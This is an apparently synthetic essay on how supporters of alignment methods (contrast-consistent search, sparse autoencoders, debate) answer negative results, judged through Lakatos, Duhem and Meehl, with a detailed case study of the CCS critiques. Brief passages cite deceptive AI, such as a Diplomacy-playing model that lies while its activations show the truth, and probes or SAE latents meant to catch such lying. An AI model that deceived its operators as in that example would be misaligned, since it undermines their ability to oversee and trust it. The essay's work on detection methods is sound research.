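# How proponents of alignment methods answer damaging negative results

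## Three alignment methods and five ways to answer a bad result

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. A negative result in this field is an experiment or a proof showing that a proposed method fails at something people expected of it, or does no better than a simpler alternative. The method's supporters usually respond in one of five ways: they narrow the claim, dispute the metric, call the test unrepresentative, promise a better version or propose a different use. Any of these responses can be a sound scientific argument or an excuse, and the wording is often much the same in both cases.

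Contrast-consistent search, sparse autoencoders and debate have each drawn enough negative results, and enough replies from proponents, to make the replies worth comparing. All three methods address the same difficulty.

### Supervising a system that outperforms its supervisor

An AI system can learn some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, by imitating a person who demonstrates them. There are other tasks that people cannot perform but can still judge. Few people could work out the joint movements for a robot's backflip, but most can tell a good backflip from a bad one. The difficult tasks are those that people can neither perform nor judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Only a player of roughly AlphaZero's strength can tell whether a move it proposes is good.

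A language model trained to imitate human text may pick up human misconceptions, and one trained on human ratings may learn to produce errors that the raters cannot detect. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that larger models alone probably won't fix this, because the problem is what the training rewards, not what the model can do. AI agents can also act faster than anyone can review their work, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and human operators may then struggle to verify the oversight.

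### Activations, probes and baselines

Contrast-consistent search and sparse autoencoders both work on a model's activations. A language model turns text into lists of numbers and transforms those lists layer by layer until it produces a prediction, and the activations are the intermediate numbers. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied Pythia-70M, a small model whose main list for each word or word fragment has 512 entries.

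*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of those numbers. For example, a model that reads restaurant reviews might have only three activations at the end of each. Someone marks a few hundred reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and a computer finds the weights that best separate the two groups, say 2, −1 and 0. A review with activations 3, 1 and 5 scores 2×3 − 1×1 + 0×5 = 5, which is above zero, so the probe classes it as favourable. A review with activations 0, 2 and 5 scores −2, so the probe classes it as unfavourable.

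Suppose the probe classifies 90% of new reviews correctly. That result has to be compared with a baseline, a simpler method that the probe must beat to be worth using. If a program that counts words like "delicious" and "stale" reaches 89%, the activations have added almost nothing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes another check, which is to give the reviews random labels and fit the probe again. If the probe also does well on random labels, its accuracy comes from its own flexibility. Even a probe that passes both checks shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the model may never use it.

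All those reviews were about restaurants. If the same probe is tested on reviews of dentists, the test is out of distribution, meaning that the test data differ in kind from the data used to train the probe. A probe that had really learned food vocabulary will do badly on this test. Safety researchers care about such tests because they most want to catch models deceiving their operators, and they have few genuine labelled examples of that behaviour.

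### What each method does

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is an attempt to build a probe for truth from a model's activations on yes-no questions, without labeled answers. The researcher completes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" once with Yes and once with No, which gives a contrast pair, and records the activations for both versions. Subtracting the average of all the Yes versions from each Yes version, and likewise for No, removes most of the trivial difference between the two words. The researcher then trains the probe, a weighted sum of the activations that assigns each version a probability of being true. Training pushes the two probabilities to add up to one and keeps them from both sitting at a half. The trained probe can answer new questions, although the training rule alone doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true". CCS depends on truth flipping under negation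 in this way and on few other things inside a model doing the same. If that holds, researchers could find out what a model has learned as distinct from what it writes. Burns and colleagues imagine an AI that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players profit from deceiving one another. Its messages might be lies even though its activations still carried the information that they were false.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a different problem. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the model hard to interpret neuron by neuron. One hypothesis is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across many neurons. An SAE is a small network trained on a large collection of activations, again without labels. It learns to rebuild each list of activations as a combination of a few units, called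 latents, chosen from a very large set. The output is the full set of latents and, for any given text, a short list of the active ones with their strengths. The latents have no names at first, so a person, or more often another language model, reads the texts that activate each latent most strongly and writes a description.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of the time. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active at once. One latent responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and others responded to lying, power-seeking and security holes in code. The hope for safety is that an overseer could watch for the worrying latents, or turn them up and down while the model runs, which is a form of steering.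 Templeton and colleagues warned that a model that represents the idea of lying does not necessarily lie.

In debate, two AI debaters receive a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements until a less informed judge picks a winner. The method doesn't examine the model's internals, and training rewards each debater only for winning. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday, where one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge assesses only the line of argument that two strong debaters chose to contest, not every consideration about the two destinations.

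The case that debate favours the truth rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In some settings this holds exactly. Suppose a debater misstates how many prime numbers there are below some huge limit. Her opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, picks a half where her count is wrong, and has her split that one too, until the dispute concerns a single number that the judge can check. In complexity theory, a judge who can only check proposed answers can decide problems in the class NP, while the same judge watching perfect debaters can decide those in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and treat the performance of human judges as an open empirical question. They hoped to train a system that answers honestly on matters far beyond the judge's ability, usually without holding a debate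 once training is over.

Testing this in 2018 was difficult because AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks. Experiments usually give the debaters more information than the judge, rather than better reasoning ability, for instance by showing them a text that the judge cannot read in full. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) compared human debates of this kind with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. The evidence on debate still comes from experiments and theory. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using a debate protocol in production.

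### Why one failed test seldom settles the matter

A team might train an SAE, use its latents to detect harmful requests, and find that a plain linear probe works better. The method may be at fault, perhaps because activations do not break down into a few separate concepts. But the team may also have built a poor SAE. Barez and colleagues report that 10–50% of the latents in a badly tuned SAE may hardly ever activate, and that two SAEs differing only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their latents. The task may also have been a poor fit for an SAE. Their survey recommends probes for concepts the researcher can name in advance and SAEs for exploring what is there. Or accuracy may have been the wrong measure, if the team's users wanted a reason they could inspect.

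So proponents can nearly always blame something other than the method. But some alternatives are more believable than others, and a well-designed experiment rules some of them out beforehand. CCS, for example, can work only if the model is able to tell true inputs from false ones and actually does so, a condition that Burns and colleagues state openly. They also fitted an ordinary probe with labels to the same activations and treated its accuracy as a ceiling. If the labelled probe succeeds and CCS fails, the information was in the activations, so proponents can't blame the failure on the model lacking it. If both fail, the test shows little about CCS.

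Debate experiments are harder to interpret. A wrong verdict may come from an inattentive judge, an unskilled honest debater, a short time limit, or evidence the judge couldn't check, and a critic has to address these possibilities before blaming debate itself. Good results can be just as ambiguous. A probe can score well by detecting something that happens to correlate with the property it is meant to detect, but supporters are slower to mention this when the score is high.

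### The five replies

Suppose a company tests a new blood-pressure drug, and patients who take it fare no better than patients on a placebo.

Narrowing the claim means replying that the method was only meant to do something smaller than what the test refuted. The company might say that the drug was for people with kidney disease, who made up a tenth of the trial. If the company wrote that into its plan before the first patient enrolled, the reply is right, and the critics have refuted a claim nobody made. In alignment papers, the list of limitations often serves as something like a trial plan. Burns and colleagues, for example, wrote in the original paper that they had not tested CCS on models that actively lie. A supporter who later repeats that caution gives up nothing, but a supporter does give something up if the caution first appears after the bad result.

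The company could instead dispute the metric, arguing that the trial should not have relied on blood pressure from a single clinic visit to judge a drug meant to prevent strokes. This argument would be right if older drugs known to prevent strokes also failed to change the single-visit reading. But anyone who rejects a metric after a failure must also reject earlier successes on the same metric.

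Or perhaps the volunteers were students with normal blood pressure. Calling the test unrepresentative means replying that it was a toy, artificial, or unlike the conditions the method is meant for. Here the reply is correct, because the drug had no high blood pressure to lower. But a trial always differs from the clinic in some way, so the reply holds only if the difference matters to how the drug works.

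Promising a better version means replying that scale or an improved variant will remove the failure. After a failed drug trial, for example, the drug's defenders might say that the tablets broke down in the stomach and that a new coating will protect them. This is ordinary good engineering if blood samples show that hardly any of the drug reached the bloodstream and the defenders commit to putting the coated tablet through the same trial. Without the samples and the commitment, the promise is easy to make, because no existing evidence can count against a tablet that hasn't been made yet.

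Changing the use means replying that the method is valuable for a different task from the one it failed. Sildenafil, for example, disappointed as a treatment for angina but succeeded as Viagra. That change was legitimate because the new use went through separate trials. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this reply for SAEs by distinguishing acting on concepts a researcher already knows from discovering concepts the researcher could not have named. Whether the reply succeeds depends on how SAEs compare with other tools for discovery, which the failures on known concepts cannot show.

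In practice the replies overlap. Proponents who say "wait for larger models" are promising a better version and also implying that today's models were an unfair test. Critics can make the same kinds of mistakes, such as exaggerating a claim before refuting it or testing a version of a method that its developers have already replaced.

### Proponents and critics are often the same people

The author lists show that some researchers who developed or favored these methods also tested them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs against simpler classifiers, and in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* the researchers admitted, "we really wanted SAEs to win!" One of them, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, had been first author on two widely used SAE designs. Rajamanoharan also co-wrote a post with Smith and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability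 team, reporting their own tests of SAEs against linear probes. In debate, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original proposal, later ran human debate experiments with Beth Barnes.

A negative result from a method's own proponents deserves extra weight. They know how to tune the method and had every reason to keep trying before they gave up, so incompetence or hostility is unlikely to explain the failure. But they often report the result and defend the method in the same document, so readers have to judge the experiment and the defence separately.

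## When defending a theory against evidence is reasonable

A researcher hangs a two-pound iron weight from a thread that ought to carry no more than one pound, and the thread holds. She might conclude that overloaded threads don't always break. She might instead suspect a magnet in the ceiling, a faulty scale, or damp that has strengthened the thread. Or she might announce that it was a "superthread", and that superthreads never break. The philosopher Imre Lakatos used this example in a 1970 essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, which he edited with Alan Musgrave.

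All of these explanations fit what she saw, but they differ in whether she can check them. She can repeat the experiment in another room, try a second scale, or dry the thread. The superthread explanation gives her nothing to check, because if the thread breaks tomorrow, she can call it an ordinary thread after all.

### Duhem and Quine on testing in bundles

The French physicist Pierre Duhem had described the general problem decades earlier, in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906, English translation 1954). A physicist cannot test a hypothesis by itself, because any prediction also depends on auxiliary hypotheses, which are assumptions about the instruments, the starting conditions and the absence of outside influences. If the prediction fails, at least one hypothesis in the group is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed", as *Five Duhemian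 Theses* (1975) quotes him. Duhem left that choice to the scientist's good sense. He also limited the point to sciences with a developed mathematical theory, and thought that comparing theory with fact followed much simpler rules elsewhere.

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the American philosopher W. V. Quine dropped that restriction and extended the bundle to the whole of science. He wrote that "any statement can be held true come what may" if we change enough elsewhere. People often combine the two views as the "Duhem-Quine thesis", though the philosopher Donald Gillies distinguishes them.

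Lakatos instead distinguished a weak and a strong reading of the thesis. The weak reading, which he thought was trivially true, is that no experiment can refute one narrowly specified claim on its own. The strong reading adds that there is no rational way to choose among the possible repairs, so the superthread is as good a repair as the magnet. Lakatos and his teacher Karl Popper both rejected the strong reading, but they disagreed about what the rule for choosing should be.

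### From Popper's ban to Lakatos's programmes

Popper admired the 1919 test of Einstein's theory of gravity, in which astronomers checked whether the Sun bends starlight. In a passage quoted in *Heads I win, tails you lose*, he was impressed by the risk, because the theory ruled out a result that everybody would have expected before Einstein. Popper wanted scientists to state beforehand which observations would refute a theory, and to accept the result. He condemned ad hoc rescues, in which someone adds an assumption or reinterprets the theory after it fails a test, just to avoid refutation. But he allowed repairs that opened the theory to new tests, and he granted that a certain stubbornness is useful, because without it people would drop theories before finding out what they could do.

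Lakatos thought that applying Popper's rule strictly would mean rejecting much of the best physics. Newton's theory had known counterexamples from the day it appeared. "All theories, in this sense, are born refuted and die refuted", he wrote, in a lecture quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*. So he proposed judging a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme, instead of a single theory.

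The theories in the series share a hard core, a few central claims that researchers have decided not to give up. For Newtonians these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. A protective belt around the core contains everything else a prediction requires, such as the number and masses of the planets or how the atmosphere bends light. When a prediction fails, the researchers change something in the belt.

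Lakatos added a condition, since without one this would let people explain anything away. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts some fact that people had no reason to expect, and if at least occasionally one of those predictions comes true. It is degenerating if the new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing.

Lakatos also distinguished three kinds of ad hoc repair. Some yield no new predictions, and others yield new predictions that all fail. The third and least obvious kind yields one or two confirmed predictions but has no connection with the programme's guiding ideas, so the programme becomes a patchwork. One of his examples of a bad repair comes from the last years of Niels Bohr's early atomic theory. Bohr's formula for the light given off by two-atom molecules contained the term m² and didn't match the measurements. His followers replaced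 m² with m(m+1), which fitted the data but had no justification in the theory.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Twice in the nineteenth century the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier defended Newton's theory by proposing a planet that nobody had seen.

The first case concerned Uranus, which by the 1840s had drifted from the path astronomers calculated for it. Their calculation depended on the law of gravitation, a list of the bodies in the solar system, the masses of those bodies, and the accuracy of the observations. Some astronomers wondered whether gravity behaved differently so far from the Sun. Le Verrier, and independently John Couch Adams in England, kept the law and added an unknown planet to the list. They used the drift to work out where that planet would have to be. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle found Neptune from the Berlin Observatory, within one degree of the position Le Verrier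 had predicted.

Mercury was the second case. Mercury's closest point to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, mostly because the other planets pull on Mercury. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that their pull left 38 arcseconds per century unexplained, about a hundredth of a degree. (Later astronomers corrected the figure to 43.) He again kept the law of gravitation, and proposed that one or more small bodies orbited inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, soon reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun. Le Verrier questioned him, believed him and calculated an orbit for the supposed planet, which became known as Vulcan.

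Astronomers looked for Vulcan on the dates when it should have crossed the Sun, and near the Sun during total eclipses. A few announced sightings that nobody could repeat. By the early twentieth century, photographic searches had ruled out a planet of the required size. In November 1915, Einstein calculated Mercury's motion from his new theory of gravity and obtained the missing 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

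In 1859 Vulcan was at least as respectable a proposal as Neptune had been. Le Verrier again kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet, he was specific enough for others to look for it, and he now had a famous precedent. By Lakatos's standard both proposals were progressive in theory when he made them, but only Neptune became progressive in fact, because astronomers found it. A reader comparing the two arguments could have seen that both ran a real risk of being proved wrong, but couldn't have worked out which planet existed.

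Some later repairs to Newton's law of gravity ran less risk of being refuted. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity falls off slightly faster than the square of the distance, with an exponent of 2.00000016 instead of 2. He had chosen the exponent to fit Mercury's orbit, so that orbit was hardly evidence for it. The Moon's orbit provided an independent test, and within about ten years more precise work on it had ruled out his suggestion.

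A defender can also make testable proposals that all fail. Lakatos imagined a Newtonian who explains a planet's unexpected path by proposing a second, unseen planet. When a new telescope fails to show it, he proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides it. A satellite finds no cloud, so he proposes that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments, and another satellite finds no field. Finding the planet, the cloud or the field would have been a triumph for Newton's theory. The problem is the repeated failure, which someone who judged each reply separately would miss.

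Physicists kept Newton's theory even after they failed to find Vulcan, the planet proposed to explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. They treated the anomaly as one unsolved problem among many, and as a refutation only after Einstein explained it. Lakatos concluded that there is "no falsification before the emergence of a better theory".

### Credit from past successes

Defending a theory in this way takes a lot of work. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990) that a theory worth this effort should already have "money in the bank, an impressive track record", and should show no clear signs of degenerating. For Meehl, a theory earns that record through successful predictions that would have been a "damn strange coincidence" if the theory were false.

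A correct prediction gives a theory little support if it was likely to come true anyway. Someone who predicts only that a treated group will do better than an untreated one has roughly an even chance of being right by luck. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a particular comet would return around the end of 1758, and it did. Without the theory, nobody had any reason to expect a comet then.

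*The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* explains the reasoning behind the rule. A strong record suggests that a theory's core is close to the truth, and if it is, the mistake is more likely to be in the belt of auxiliary assumptions around it. Meehl thought a strong record justified only repairs that were not ad hoc.

By this standard, Le Verrier was justified in proposing Vulcan in 1859, even though he turned out to be wrong. No scientific theory at the time had a better record than Newton's. A record like that justifies looking for the fault elsewhere, but the theory's defenders still need evidence for the specific fault they propose.

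Meehl's rule disadvantages new ideas, which have had little time to build a track record. Lakatos was more lenient, and thought a young programme should be protected from an established rival "for a while", provided it would count as progressive if the rival did not exist. Most alignment methods are young enough for this difference to matter.

### Feyerabend's objection

Paul Feyerabend, a friend of Lakatos and his most persistent critic, asked in the same 1970 volume how long "a while" is. He pointed out that what looks like degeneration may be the beginning of a much longer advance, so a standard with no time limit gives no grounds for rejecting any theory. If Lakatos does set a limit, he is open to his own complaint against strict followers of Popper, that they kill theories too early, because if it was reasonable to wait this long, "why not wait a little longer?"

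Lakatos's own examples strengthen the objection. In 1815 William Prout proposed that all atoms are built from hydrogen, so every atomic weight should be a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's was measured at 35.5. Prout's supporters answered that the samples must be impure, even though chemists had put them through every purification they knew. This answer was close to the truth, although it looked like an excuse. Natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights near 35 and 37. Chemical purification could not have separated them because they behave alike in chemical reactions. Lakatos dates the dispute from 1815 to 1911.

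Peter Urbach, who worked closely with Lakatos, made the opposite mistake of writing off a programme too early. In 1974 he judged that attempts to explain group differences in IQ scores by environment were a degenerating programme. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Flynn showed thirteen years later that scores had risen sharply from one generation to the next, which heredity couldn't explain, and the environmental programme became more successful than its hereditarian rival.

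Lakatos replied, in a 1971 essay reprinted in *The Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, that his rules were a way to assess existing theories and a code of scientific honesty, not advice. He admitted that it is very difficult to decide when a programme has degenerated beyond hope. In his view, scientists may carry on with a degenerating programme as long as they acknowledge its failures.

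Lakatos's standards can judge a research programme to be degenerating, but they don't require scientists to abandon it. Feyerabend thought this conceded that the standards have no force. He compared them to a state whose police may call people criminals but may never arrest anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no developed answer in Lakatos's surviving letters and treats the problem as open.

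Feyerabend was right that Lakatos never set a deadline for giving up a failing theory. But the duty to acknowledge failures is still useful, because funders and users can act on an honest record even if the philosopher won't tell them how. Readers can check whether a proponent has kept such a record by looking for the failures in the proponent's papers. A defence can also be unsupported when it is made, even if it later proves right. Prout's supporters turned out to be largely right about chlorine, but in 1860 they had no evidence that the samples were mixed, and a fair reader then would have told them so.

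### Defending a method

These philosophers were all writing about theories, which people mainly want to be true. People want a method to do a job better than the alternatives with the resources available.

The search for longitude at sea shows the difference. A navigator who knows the time at a reference port can compare it with local time to work out how far east or west the ship is. Galileo proposed getting the reference time from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, which are regular and visible through a telescope. The astronomy was correct, but nobody could keep a telescope on Jupiter from a rolling ship. The method worked well on land, where French surveyors used it to redraw the map of France. This was a different use of the method, and it was tested separately and succeeded.

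At sea, navigators mainly chose between two other methods. They could measure the Moon's position against the stars, which needed only modest equipment but took about four hours of calculation until Nevil Maskelyne's tables, published from 1767, cut this to about half an hour. Or they could carry one of the accurate new clocks that John Harrison had pioneered, which cost hundreds of pounds. The Moon remained the sensible choice for many ships until clocks became cheap, and none of this required anyone to change their mind about the astronomy.

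Evidence for the theory behind a method is a weak answer to the complaint that another method works better with fewer resources. A method can also succeed even if its theory is false. Navigators, for example, still calculate star positions as if the sky turned around the Earth.

Lakatos described scientific tests as "three-cornered fights between rival theories and experiment", and Newton's theory survived its trouble with Mercury for over fifty years partly because it had no rival. A new method, by contrast, nearly always has a rival from the start, which is whatever people were already using. Losing to that baseline can therefore count against the method immediately, if the comparison was fair. The comparison is unfair if the critic spent far more time tuning the baseline than the new method.

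Feyerabend's question about waiting also becomes easier to handle, because it involves two separate decisions. Someone who has to choose a method today should go by today's results. For researchers deciding whether to keep developing the losing method, Lakatos's patience makes sense. A promise of a better version is relevant only to the decision about further development.

By Lakatos's original definition, Einstein's explanation of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit did not count as a novel prediction, because astronomers had known about the anomaly for decades. Lakatos later accepted his colleague Elie Zahar's proposal that a known fact still counts if nobody designed the theory to explain it. For an alignment method, the equivalent of a novel prediction is success on a task that its designers did not use while building it.

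### Four questions to ask of a reply

A reader can put the same four questions to any reply to a negative result.

1. Was the narrower claim on record before the failure? A caution in the original paper counts for less if its authors advertised the larger claim everywhere else.

2. Does the reply predict a result that could fail? "There is a planet of roughly this size inside Mercury's orbit" does. "Something we haven't thought of must be pulling on Mercury" does not.

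3. Did anyone test that prediction, and how did it go? This is what separated Neptune from Vulcan. If nobody has run the test, the reply remains a conjecture, and its proponents can't yet count it as an answer. If several such predictions have failed in a row, the next one deserves less patience.

4. Would the proponent have accepted a success on the same test? Nobody can observe what a person would have done, but the record often helps, for instance if the proponent reported good scores on the same benchmark a year earlier. Critics face the question in reverse: one who would have shrugged off a good score as an artefact of the test has no business treating a bad score as decisive.

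## Contrast-consistent search against random probes and simple clustering

Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) in December 2022. Within six months, Fabien Roger and Scott Emmons had each pointed out that much cruder procedures come close to its performance. Burns answered Roger publicly, almost point by point. Burns had already made the case for CCS in the paper and a blog post, so readers can compare those answers with claims that predate the criticism.

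### From a question to an answer

Before it trains a probe, CCS has to remove the effect of wording on the activations for the Yes and No versions of each contrast pair. Suppose a model had a single activation with a baseline of about 10 after Yes and about 4 after No, and that it was 1 higher for true statements and 1 lower for false ones. Take four questions, two with the answer Yes and two with the answer No. The Yes versions give 11, 11, 9 and 9, and the No versions give 3, 3, 5 and 5. CCS normalises each group by subtracting its average, which is 10 for Yes and 4 for No. This leaves 1, 1, −1 and −1 for the Yes versions and −1, −1, 1 and 1 for the No versions, so the sign now distinguishes true statements from false ones.

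This depends on the mix of questions. If the right answer to all four were Yes, the Yes versions would all be 11 and the No versions all 3, and subtracting the averages would leave only zeros. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) reports that on IMDB film reviews, accuracy dropped considerably once the split between the two answers reached 20 to 80. Burns and colleagues had balanced all their datasets, which requires knowing the answers.

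The probe then gives the Yes version a probability p₊ of being true and the No version a probability p₋. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = (p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The loss is the sum of a consistency term and a confidence term. The confidence term is the square of the smaller probability, and it penalises a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. A probe that assigns 1 and 0 has a loss of zero, while one that assigns 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

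A probe that ignores its input and gives every statement the same probability p has a loss of (2p − 1)² + p², or 5p² − 4p + 1, which is smallest at p = 0.4. At that point the consistency term is 0.04 and the confidence term is 0.16, for a total of 0.2. A trained probe with a loss above 0.2 therefore does worse, by CCS's own measure, than one that ignores its input.

CCS averages p₊ and 1 − p₋ and answers Yes if the result is above a half, which happens exactly when p₊ is larger than p₋. Because only this comparison determines the answer, a probe can be accurate and still have a high loss. For example, if the probe assigns 0.95 to a statement and 0.90 to its denial, CCS answers Yes, even though both are rated almost certainly true and the loss is about 1.5.

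The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", but Burns and colleagues proposed a way to settle this without labels. If two statements fall in opposite groups, one must be false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement, and the group containing that statement is the false one. In their experiments, they instead scored each probe on the test questions with each end taken as "true" and kept the higher accuracy. They disclosed this in a single sentence. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later used the "and" method to make CCS fully unsupervised in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*.

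### The claims of December 2022

Burns and colleagues mainly compared CCS with zero-shot answering, which means giving the model a question without worked examples and taking the answer it rates more likely. They first adjusted the zero-shot answers so that each option came up equally often, which raised the baseline by about five points. CCS averaged 71.2% and zero-shot 67.2%. The abstract describes this as a 4% gain across six models and ten datasets, but the average excludes one of the models, T0, because it had been trained on nine of the datasets. CCS beat zero-shot on four of the remaining five models and lost by two points on RoBERTa. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

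Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting absurd answers before the question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the Moon. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 80%. This was promising for a method meant to work when a model's output is false. But the absurd answers hardly affected most of the other models, and correct answers in the same position had a similar effect. They acknowledged that the prompt may have lowered accuracy just by being unusual.

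In *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits*, a companion post for alignment researchers, Burns (2022) wrote that the paper did not show that existing models have beliefs in any meaningful sense. It also did not show that CCS could separate a model's beliefs from what a human would say, recover superhuman knowledge, or catch a deceptive model. Burns guessed that the truth-like features in current models correspond roughly to what a human would call true, "and that's it". Burns also admitted that CCS sometimes did no better than chance and seemed less consistent on autoregressive models, which generate text one word at a time.

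The same post contained a more ambitious argument about future models. Burns expected them to represent only a small number of truth-like features, including whether a statement is actually true. A search like CCS could list all of these features, and probably one to three more bits of information would then identify the model's own belief.

### Roger's experiments

Roger published follow-up experiments in March 2023. Roger thought the research direction promising but felt that people had got "a bit carried away" with the results. The experiments used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, an autoregressive model, and only datasets on which a probe trained on labels reached at least 90% accuracy, so missing information could not explain a poor CCS result.

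In CCS's favour, a single probe trained on all the datasets together was about as accurate as separate probes trained on each, so CCS was not just picking up a different quirk of each dataset.

Roger then tested untrained probes with random weights. They averaged about 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets, partly because the scoring rule lets the experimenter reverse the answers of any probe that scores below 50%. For example, if four random probes score 80%, 70%, 30% and 20%, their average is 50%, as expected by chance. Reversing the last two changes their scores to 70% and 80%, which raises the average to 75%.

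If the probes were guessing at random, taking the better of each probe's original and reversed scores would not help much. It would give an average accuracy of about 52% on 400 test questions, the size of most of the paper's test sets. To reach 75%, random directions must already correlate strongly with the right answer, positively or negatively. On these easy datasets, the difference between right and wrong answers is spread across so much of the activations that almost any probe detects it.

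Next, Roger ran CCS repeatedly and required each new probe to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones, so that it could not reuse their directions. After 20 rounds, accuracy had fallen only slightly. On UnifiedQA, removing the first CCS direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. Roger concluded that there were at least 20 candidates for the model's beliefs, and that choosing among them and their combinations would take at least 20 bits, far more than Burns had suggested.

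The loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.2, which is the loss a probe would get by always answering 0.4. These probes often confidently rated both members of a pair true, or both false. They still tended to be more confident about the right member, which is why they were still accurate. The paper's first figure showed a clean separation between Yes and No answers, but it used the training questions, which the caption did not mention. When Roger drew the same chart for test questions, an extra bump appeared around 0.5, where the contradictory pairs end up.

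Roger also added a few words after the answer, such as "That's right!". This made CCS much less accurate on GPT-J's last layer, though a probe trained with labels still did well there. CCS lost less accuracy eight layers earlier.

### Clustering the contrast pairs without the CCS loss

Emmons made a different point in May 2023, that two simpler ways to exploit contrast pairs had done almost as well as CCS in results Burns and colleagues published themselves. Both methods subtract the No activations from the Yes activations for each question. Principal component analysis (PCA) then takes the direction along which the differences vary most, while the other method looks for a direction along which they fall into two tight groups. The two methods averaged 70.1% and 70.2%, against 71.2% for CCS.

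CCS had attracted attention largely because its loss expressed a logical property of truth. Emmons argued that the contrast pairs did nearly all the work, and that once researchers have them, standard methods find the direction almost as well. A 2016 study of word representations had done something similar for gender. It ran PCA on ten differences such as "she" minus "he", and gender has no special logic of negation. (Emmons worried that those results might be cherry-picked.)

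A short derivation, which Emmons credits to Nora Belrose, makes the similarity less surprising. Let X be a probe's raw score for the Yes version and Y its score for the No version, both averaging zero after normalisation. PCA looks for the largest variance of X − Y, which equals

E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

where E means the average over all questions. The first two terms are large when scores are far from zero, which amounts to confidence. The last term raises the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which amounts to consistency. So PCA rewards roughly what the CCS loss rewards, although nobody designed it with truth in mind.

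The comparison doesn't change the reported accuracy, but it weakens the explanation that CCS works because few features other than truth are consistent under negation. Burns and colleagues reported the comparison in their own paper and read it as a sign that truth is a salient feature, meaning one that stands out strongly in the activations.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, supported Emmons on the consistency term but found an exception to the claim about PCA. On five datasets where CCS did well with Llama-2-7b, they trained probes with one term at a time. Accuracy ranged from 81% to 100% with only the confidence term, and from 60% to 70% with only the consistency term, which expresses the logic of negation. They found that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions where activations vary a lot, as PCA does.

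PCA matched CCS on those datasets when Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the answer word. When they read them at the full stop after it, PCA fell to between 51% and 56% on three datasets where CCS still scored above 90%. The CCS loss can therefore make a large difference, but in a setting the 2022 experiments did not cover.

### Burns's reply to Roger

Burns thanked Roger, agreed with most of the findings and objected mainly to how Roger interpreted them.

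Roger had written that CCS beats random probes, "but not by a huge margin". Burns answered that even where random probes do best, going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts errors fivefold, from 25 in a hundred to 5. Burns is right that this is a large margin, but the example comes from easy datasets. Across the paper's five models, CCS made 28.8 errors in a hundred and zero-shot made 32.8, a reduction of about an eighth. Burns doubted that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets, which may be true, but the paper has no measurements of them. Burns agreed that future work should use random probes as a baseline.

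Burns responded to the 20 orthogonal probes by saying that "we definitely weren't claiming to find a uniquely good direction". This narrows the claim, and the paper supports the narrower version. Burns and colleagues wrote that CCS "may approximately find" a representation of truth that holds across tasks, and never called it the only one. The companion post is harder to reconcile with Roger's result because it predicted a small number of truth-like features.

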